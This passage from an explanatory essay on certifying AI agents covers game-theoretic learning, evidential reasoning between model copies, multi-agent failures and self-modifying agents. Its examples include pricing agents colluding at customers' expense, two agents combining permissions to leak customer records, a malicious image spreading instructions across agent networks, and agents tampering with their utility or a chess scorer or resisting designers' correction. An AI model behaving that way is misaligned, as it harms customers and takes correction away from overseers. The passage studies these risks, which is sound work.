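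In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two players with deterministic strategies cannot both learn to predict each other perfectly and respond well to their predictions. If they did, the matcher would show the same side as its opponent, and the opponent would show the side the matcher didn't, so the coins would have to match and differ at once.

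Randomising would solve this, but a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless two actions are exactly tied. Foster and Young (2001) added a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero and rational players don't randomise. In almost every such game, the players fail to learn to predict each other and do not reach a Nash equilibrium.

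### An oracle that can toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a mathematical device in 2015 that solves this problem. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult the oracle. Answering questions about those programs requires a stronger oracle, which in turn can't answer questions about programs that consult it.

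A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs heads greater than $p$?", where the program uses the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

That last rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output heads, then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because yes makes the program output tails and no makes it output heads. Answering yes 60% of the time would also fail, because the program would then output heads 40% of the time, and the oracle should always answer no when that probability is below one half. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs heads with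 probability one half, the value at which the oracle is allowed to randomise. The road builders and their mapmaker could agree on a forecast in the same way.

With this oracle, players no longer have to simulate each other. To find the probability that its opponent will show heads, a player can ask the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. To choose an action, the player asks the oracle which of its options is worth more. If they are tied, the oracle's answer is random, so the player's action is random too.

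### What the players learn

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to the oracle and random bits, so it includes all ordinary computable strategies, as well as best responses to any reasonable prior over the set itself.

Nachbar's result does not apply to this set because the set breaks his third condition. One of its strategies uses a list of all programs. In round $t$, it asks the oracle what program number $t$ would do, then does something else. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action that this strategy would not take. Foster and Young's argument fails because there are only countably many strategies and nobody can add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs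 so that two actions are exactly tied. Real players have no such help, so Foster and Young's result is still a fair warning about them.

The first theorem covers known games that the players repeat forever. If every player is Bayesian and its prior covers the whole set, then for any $\varepsilon$, their play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium from some point on. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, even without instructions to randomise.

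Unknown games are harder, because a Bayesian player may never explore them, just as the server agent never ran the backup command that it wrongly thought would wipe the disk. Wyeth and colleagues get round this with Thompson sampling, in which each player acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis until later rewards count for little, and then draws again. Let $V_i^*$ be the most that player $i$ could expect from some point on if it knew the game and the other strategies, and $V_i$ what it can expect from its own strategy. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

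$$\Pr\left(V_i^* - V_i \ge \varepsilon\right) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

This holds in every computable game, even if the players start out unaware that other players exist.

Both theorems require all the players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A purchasing agent and a dishonest seller have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

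Agents that reach an equilibrium can still end up with a bad outcome. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

### Right in the end, but nobody knows when

A program can approximate some reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies in the second theorem can be limit-computable. A quantity $f(x)$ is limit-computable if some program $\varphi$ produces a series of guesses that converge on it:

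$$f(x) = \lim_{k \to \infty} \varphi(x, k)$$

The definition puts no bound on the error in guess number $k$. By contrast, a program can compute pi to a hundred decimal places and stop once it has them.

Whether a program ever stops is an example of a question with a limit-computable answer. We can start with the guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end. But if the guess is still "no" after a year, we can't tell whether it is final.

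This leaves a certifier with two unknowns. A player that approximates its strategy doesn't know how long to compute before its next move is close to the right one. Even with perfect computation, the theorem doesn't specify how many rounds the players need to get near equilibrium. If a buyer wants to know that its agent will do nearly as well as possible against its sellers within 10,000 orders, the theorem can't confirm it, because it is equally consistent with that taking 10 billion orders, whereas a test with 3,000 clean runs, despite its own weaknesses, produces a number.

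The bound on a Bayesian learner's total log loss helps a little, but it does not restrict when the loss occurs. A seller can behave honestly until some chosen order and then cheat, just as a grim trigger strategy can cooperate for a million rounds and then defect. All the loss that the bound allows could come from that one order. The certifier would also need to know how much probability the agent gave to this seller's strategy.

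The theorem shows that, in principle, agents who learn about one another can have consistent beliefs without any of them being simpler than the rest. But it doesn't provide the conditions or the confidence level needed for a certificate.

### Agents that learn from their own actions

The players in these theorems learn about others from what they observe, but they do not treat their own choices as evidence about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that do. Such an agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent's own policy and everything around it. It updates those beliefs on each action it takes as well as on what happens next.

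Suppose the server agent shares its machine with another agent and suspects that both run on the same model. If it is about to delete old log files because the disk is nearly full, it has reason to expect the other agent to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of link a functional similarity and give two common causes: the agents share an origin, such as the same base model, or they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem.

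They measure the link by comparing how likely the agent thinks a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ are together with how likely it thinks they are separately:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to have either of two policies, and is sure that the only other agent is a copy of it. It then gives each matching pair of policies a probability of 1/2. If it treated the two agents' policies as independent, it would give each of those pairs a probability of 1/4, so $S$ is one bit. If the agent's own policy gives it no information about the other's, $S$ is zero.

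Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with linked beliefs never predicts worse, averaged over the worlds it considers possible, than it would with the links removed. It may predict worse in a particular world where the agents are less alike than it expected. To give such agents a grain of truth, the researchers construct an ideal predictor that can handle worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor. This predictor is an alternative to the reflective oracle and is just as far from being a practical program.

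### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Linked beliefs can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, against a copy of itself, with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Let $s$ be the probability that the other acts as the agent does, whichever action that is. If the agent treats its choice as evidence, the expected payoffs are

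$$\text{cooperate: } 3s \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s + 5(1-s) = 5 - 4s$$

Cooperating is better when $3s > 5 - 4s$, or $s > 5/7$ (about 71%), so the other player doesn't have to be an exact copy.

An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect instead. Its choice cannot affect the other agent's decision, so it assigns the same probability $q$ to the other agent cooperating, whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is always more.

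Philosophers call these two rules evidential and causal decision theory. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken, while one following causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects.

The case for causal decision theory is that the twins choose separately, so neither choice affects the other. Defecting gets a twin 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A friend who could see the other twin's choice would therefore advise defecting in either case. One twin's choice may be evidence of the other's, but confusing evidence with influence is a familiar mistake. For example, people who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but cancelling an appointment doesn't make anyone healthier.

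A defender of evidential decision theory can answer that someone who already knows her symptoms learns nothing more about her health by deciding to see a doctor, so the theory wouldn't tell her to cancel. Each twin, however, does learn from its own choice what the other will choose. If they are exact copies in the same situation, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so payoffs of 5 and 0 never occur. Evidential twins get 3 each and causal twins get 1 each. The causal theorist can reply that the situation rewards a certain kind of agent, and that each evidential twin still gave up two points it could have had by defecting.

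The debate between evidential and causal reasoning is unsettled. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its control, and agents that are merely similar as much less so, but they ask how this would work. Meulemans and colleagues favor evidential reasoning, partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. Their other reason is that today's foundation models estimate how likely one thing is given another, and do not easily support the interventions that causal reasoning requires. This is a reason to expect some AI systems to reason evidentially, but it doesn't show that they do or should.

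### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation between twins isn't a Nash equilibrium, because each could gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including what it infers about others from its own actions, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one account of how their policies are related, which they use to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently.

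In infinitely repeated games, these agents provably come arbitrarily close to the subjective kind of equilibrium. They need a grain of truth, and they must give every possible action some probability, which avoids the division by zero that arises when agents are certain of their own choices. Reaching the other kind of equilibrium takes further conditions.

An agent's beliefs have to match what happens, but nothing checks its beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Two cooperating twins may each believe that if one defected, the other would too. As long as both cooperate, they never find out whether this is true.

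### How copies find out that they are copies

In another example, Meulemans and colleagues let two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without telling them that they are identical. Each agent maximizes only its payoff in the current round, so the prospect of retaliation doesn't affect its choice. It initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy. If the other isn't a copy, the agent assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating is better exactly when the agent's probability that the other is a copy is above 1/2.

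Because the agents are identical, they always make the same move. Each match is evidence that they are copies, since independent agents would sometimes differ. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from the range would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\, m_k}$$

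For example, suppose that 5% of the policies always defect against a defector, and that in each round half of the others that have not yet cooperated do so. Then $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance of a copy, starting from 10% | Chance of a copy, starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 28% | 13% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 50.4% | 28% |
| No limit | – | approaches 45% |

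Both pairs defect for the first four rounds. The pair that started at 10% then cooperates forever. The pair that started at 4% never gets past one half, because a policy of always defecting still explains what it sees too well, so it keeps defecting forever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$, because the description of a world with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. Real agents may have quite different priors, and an evaluator can't infer them from a few rounds of play.

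### Strangers and copies

Cooperation between copies is not always what their users want. Suppose two rival shops let AI agents set their prices. Each shop earns 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices. If only one charges low prices, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with "cooperating" now meaning keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

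An evaluator tests one of the agents against unrelated pricing programs, over single rounds so that retaliation plays no part. The agent's choice tells it nothing about what these programs will do, so evidential and causal reasoning lead to the same action:

| How the agent reasons | Against a stranger | Against a copy it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Low price | Low price, 1 each |
| Evidentially | Low price | High price, 3 each |

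Testers could not tell which kind of agent this is from three thousand test runs without a failure against unfamiliar agents. If both shops then rent the same model, the result may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed the agent and the two agents have never exchanged a message.

Similarity can also cause trouble when agents need to act differently. Suppose two server agents must each choose one of two time slots for a large backup, and the machine can handle only one at a time. If they choose independently and at random, they will clash half the time, but if they are deterministic copies with the same instructions and information, they will clash every time.

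How much this matters for current systems depends on how alike two instances of a model are. The instances may have different instructions and histories, and their outputs usually involve some randomness. An evidential agent also acts on its own estimate of the similarity, which may be wrong. The theorems describe ideal agents, so they do not establish how any particular language model reasons.

A certificate for an agent that will meet others therefore has to state which others it covers, and whether they include copies of the agent. Testing against copies is easy, because the evaluator can simply start a second instance. But the evaluator also has to decide whether to tell the agent whom it faces, and how long to run each test. In the example with identical agents, the pair began cooperating permanently only after the first four rounds, so a test that stopped there would have recorded only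 defection.

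## Do agents that pass alone stay reliable together?

Evaluators usually test one agent at a time, but companies run several at once, and those agents may interact with someone else's agents. A group of certified agents still needs to be tested together, because each certificate holds only under stated conditions, and adding a second agent changes the conditions for the first.

### Two agents within their limits

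Suppose the company's server has 100 gigabytes of free disk space. One agent makes backups, another stores reports, and each may use up to 60 gigabytes. An evaluator tests each agent on a separate copy of the server. Neither goes over 60 gigabytes, so the disk never fills up and both agents pass. When the company runs them together, they try to write up to 120 gigabytes. The disk fills up, and the database stops because it has no room for new orders. Both agents followed their rules, but neither agent's rules mentioned the size of the disk.

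The company can fix this by giving each agent 50 gigabytes. Some limits are harder to divide. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything off the server, while the other can send email but can't open the records. Neither can leak a customer's address alone. But if they share a notes folder, the first can copy an address into its notes and the second can attach those notes to an email.

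*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach one alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, such as reading records, sending email and leaking a record, and a rule that the first two together give the third. A diagram whose arrows each link one capability to one other cannot represent that rule, so a safety check that uses such a diagram will miss the leak.

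*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which an agent is unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a dangerous program. The problem also affects the protocols that agents use to communicate. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a protocol that passes on a tool's output without sanitizing it, and a bridge that feeds this output into a second protocol, which grants permissions. Analyzing either protocol alone would not reveal the fault.

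These results show that guarantees that hold for each agent alone can fail when the agents run together, but not how often this happens. If two agents share no disk, folder, budget or customer, their separate certificates usually remain valid.

### Ten reviewers

Suppose a company has ten agents review each piece of another agent's work, and each reviewer misses 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss a given error is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. But if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all miss the same errors, in which case 1% of errors still get through.

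Most real groups probably fall between these extremes. Let $c$ be the share of errors that every reviewer misses, and let $m$ be the chance that a reviewer misses any other error, independently of the rest. Then the probability that all $k$ reviewers miss an error is

$$c + (1-c)\,m^k$$

In this table, each reviewer misses 1% of errors in total:

| Errors that every reviewer misses ($c$) | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Ten reviewers |
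|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | $10^{-18}$% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.108% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.503% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first column of results is the same in every row, so the company can't learn from testing one reviewer how much the others will help. The evaluator has to give all ten the same errors and count the ones that nobody catches. If at least one reviewer caught each of 3,000 errors, the 3/n rule would put the rate of joint misses below 0.1%, but no practical test could confirm a rate of $10^{-20}$.

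We have good reason to expect AI reviewers to miss the same errors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that leading models are expensive to train, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models. The training data of different models also overlap, so reviewers bought from different companies may not be independent. Reviewers that can see each other's verdicts could also influence one another. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) uses the term "collective sycophancy" for what may happen when several agents that each tend to agree too readily share an environment.

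### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which they took to require moving left. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing each version only with others trained on the same conventions would not have revealed the problem.

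Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as agents with different goals reaching an outcome when another was possible that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars and overfishing are both examples. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they took too much in total. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

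Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. The researchers inferred collusion from the margins. A program can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude, and these programs were much simpler than today's language models.

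Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. But they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing a goal that harms the group or its customers.

Small errors can also build up when agents neither clash nor collude. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked how many factual questions it could still answer from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. An evaluator who tested only one rewrite might accept the average loss of roughly 6% per rewrite.

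### One model, alone and in a team

In the more recent *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

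The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure that no program could meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients. Even without any unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

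The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times for each of five Claude models from Anthropic. The table shows the difference between the team's average safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

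| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A buyer could not have predicted either gap from the single-agent score or from the other gap.

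The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

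This explanation is plausible but not certain. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts, and it had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The coders were also arguably following instructions when they kept to their own parts of the program, so a company that certifies a coder for staying within its assignment might be certifying the habit that caused the trouble.

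An earlier study, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), found a similar pattern in consulting and software tasks. On average, groups scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics, and human raters also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

### When more agents help

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to repair their teams by adding dedicated reviewers, having the coders review each other, or having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

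The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to the range of single agents on the sepsis task, but still left the Opus 4.6 team eight points short on the news task. In a set of consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above that of a single agent. A checker therefore seems to work best when it is clearly responsible for the overall result and has the power to change it, at least for the Claude models in the study.

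Redundancy can help too, if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the company goes with the majority on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents are copies that always agree, it is wrong 10% of the time. Copies still help with faults outside the model, such as a machine crash, because a copy on another machine can carry on.

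The benefit also depends on how many agents have to fail before the system does. Ten independent reviewers are safer than one, because a single good reviewer is enough to catch an error. But if ten agents each have permission to delete the database, a single bad agent is enough to lose it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and their errors are independent, the company's risk is

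$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

If the agents are copies that always fail together, the risk stays at 1%. Shared failures make reviewers less useful, but here they reduce the chance of an accident.

Agents that fail together can also concentrate the damage. Consider 10,000 purchasing agents that each fail on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and a small support team can deal with them. If they all fail together, nothing goes wrong for almost three years on average, and then 10,000 customers need help on the same day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a certificate that gives only the average omits whether the agents tend to fail together, which the support team needs to know.

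### A simulated market

Unlike the coders in those teams, who all worked for one employer, agents in a market work for different people, and some gain when others choose badly. In a project led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, to study this. Assistant agents represent customers, who might want a Mexican restaurant that serves a particular dish and has free parking, and service agents represent the businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so nobody loses money if an agent chooses badly.

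The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only with an ideal search system, and performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

An evaluator who tested a purchasing agent with one seller at a time could not have found this bias toward the first offer, because the first offer would have been the only one. The bias may have changed in size since 2025, but a test with one seller would still miss it. In a real market, sellers who discovered the bias would have a reason to reply faster, even with worse offers. The agent's own behaviour would then make the mix of offers it receives different from the one in its test.

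### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes what it predicts. Write $\theta$ for the model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once people use that model. If the company regularly retrains the model on the latest data, then

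$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(\theta; z)\bigr]$$

Here $z$ is a data point and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts $z$. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model.

Suppose a purchasing agent forecasts the price of a part, and sellers can see the forecast. Sellers in one market react weakly, charging $40 plus 60% of the forecast, while sellers in another react strongly, charging $4 plus 120% of it. The agent's first forecast is $60 in both markets, and each month the company resets the forecast to the previous month's price in that market.

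| Month | Forecast, weak reaction | Price, weak reaction | Forecast, strong reaction | Price, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $76.00 | $60.00 | $76.00 |
| 2 | $76.00 | $85.60 | $76.00 | $95.20 |
| 3 | $85.60 | $91.36 | $95.20 | $118.24 |
| 4 | $91.36 | $94.82 | $118.24 | $145.89 |
| Later | approaches $100 | approaches $100 | keeps rising | keeps rising |

After the first month, the two markets look identical. A closed test on that month's prices would also find no error in the new forecast of $76, but the forecast is $9.60 too low in one market and $19.20 too low in the other.

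The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues explains why only one market settles down. Let $\varepsilon$ be the sensitivity, meaning the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. If the loss is half the squared error, $(\theta - z)^2/2$, both numbers are 1, so the sensitivity must be below 1. The sensitivity is 0.6 in the first market, where each retraining cuts the distance to the stable forecast of $100 by 40%, and 1.2 in the second.

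A company can estimate the sensitivity by using different forecasts in two similar regions. If a forecast of $60 leads to a price of $76, and a forecast of $70 leads to a price of $82, the price rose by $6 when the forecast rose by $10, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.6.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, points out that the theorem does not require realizability. The company needs a limit on how strongly the sellers react, but not a correct model of them. This makes the theorem more useful to a certifier than many of the guarantees for Bayesian learners.

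The theorem's other conditions are hard to meet. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the condition on the loss's curvature, its smoothness or the sensitivity fails. The theorem requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere, which the loss of a large neural network generally does not do. The theorem also treats the market's reaction as a fixed function of the current model, but sellers who are learning may react differently to the same model next month. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

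A stable result may also be bad for the user. In the first market, the forecast eventually becomes exact, but by then the company is paying $100 for a part that cost $76 in the first month. Retraining reduced the forecast error, as the company had asked, without accounting for the price.

### Who governs the other agents

A company's options for dealing with these problems depend on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines three tiers of deployment by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents have in common.

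| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | The shared framework | Each organisation and the framework |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, plus collective action |

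The two agents that filled the disk belong to the first tier. Their owner can test them together, change their limits and put one of them in charge of safety. A certificate can cover the whole group, as long as it lists the members and the owner retests the group when the list changes.

In the second tier, a purchasing agent might use an online marketplace whose sellers have all accepted the same terms. The marketplace could hold offers for a minute and then show them in random order, so that replying first gives no advantage. But a buyer usually can't inspect a seller's agent or require its owner to use a different model. A certificate for the buyer's agent would therefore depend partly on the marketplace enforcing its terms.

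In an open environment, the buyer doesn't know who the other agents are or whether they follow any rules. Its certificate can still cover what its own agent controls, such as never spending more than the budget. To promise more, the buyer has to state what it assumes about the other agents. Engineers do this with assume-guarantee contracts.

A company can move between tiers without changing its agent, for instance by connecting an internal agent to the open web. The agent's users can also change. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun to use services that companies run for their customers. A company that tested its support agent only with people may therefore be serving other agents without having decided to.

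The framework draws on existing research and conversations with industry, but doesn't estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. There is still little experience to base such estimates on. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start several workers. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits.

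Simulations suggest how quickly trouble could spread if that changes. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they interacted. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, the image would reach a million agents in about 20 steps. A company that knew about the image could make its own agent ignore it but could not repair agents that belonged to others.

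## What is a certificate worth once the system changes itself?

A certificate for a group of agents lists its members, but a member can change without anyone replacing it. Developers now build agents that save lessons, write their own tools and revise their own instructions as they work. Companies often want such agents because they can learn from their mistakes. But after an agent changes itself, the evaluator's results may no longer describe the system in use.

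### What can change after approval

At least six parts of the server agent could change after an evaluator approves it.

| What changes | Example | What the change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent saves a note after each job | Any later job for which it reads the note |
| Instructions | It adds a standing rule to clear old logs without asking | Every job the rule applies to |
| Tools | It writes a script for tidying folders and keeps it | Every job that uses the script |
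| Scaffold code | It rewrites the program that carries out its commands | Every job |
| Weights | The model trains on records of its own work | Every job, in ways that are hard to read from the weights |
| Successor model | The company switches to the provider's next release | Every job |

In all six cases, the system now running is strictly not the one the evaluator tested. But a certificate that lapsed with every saved note would be useless, so the practical question is whether a change affects the certified property. A note with the printer's new address almost certainly doesn't. A note that the finance team has finished with its shared folder might be correct in March but lead the agent to delete the annual accounts in April. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because one line in the instructions can matter more than a thousand lines of new code.

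Detecting that something has changed is easier. For each file the agent depends on, the company can compute a fingerprint (a short code that changes when the file does) and compare it with the one from the day of the test. It can't do this for the weights of a model it rents, so it has to rely on the provider to announce changes.

### Would an agent preserve its own goals?

In 2008 the AI researcher Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions also pursue it. If so, a capable agent with good goals might protect them without outside help. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested this argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

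In their model, an agent can change its own policy or utility function at every step. The utility function at step $t$, written $u_t$, gives each moment a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later scores count for less. One way to value the future is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_t(\text{history up to step } k)\right]$$

where the agent judges every later step by its present utility function and correctly predicts which policy will be choosing its actions by then. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic. An ignorant agent also uses $u_t$, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing every action. A hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with whatever utility function it will have at each later step.

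Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function, which rewards winning, with one that always returns 1. To add some made-up numbers, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Playing properly scores 0.5 a step. After the switch, the program's utility no longer depends on how it plays, and it scores 0.05 a step by the original measure.

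| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent would get 0.5 by switching, but it doesn't foresee that the change will affect its moves. The server agent made a similar mistake when it deleted its own notes.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The guarantee covers only the situations that arise, so a later policy might behave badly in those the agent never reaches.

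The theorem does not rule out every way of cheating. A realistic chess program would not change its utility function, but it might change the chessboard program to report a win after every move. Like the earlier theorem about updateless agents, this one assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it. It also gives no protection against a bad original goal. Preserving such a goal makes matters worse, because a realistic agent has reason to resist designers who try to correct it. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score.

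Small imperfections can undo the result as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose every choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one by its own valuation. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the most it can lose from that point on is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

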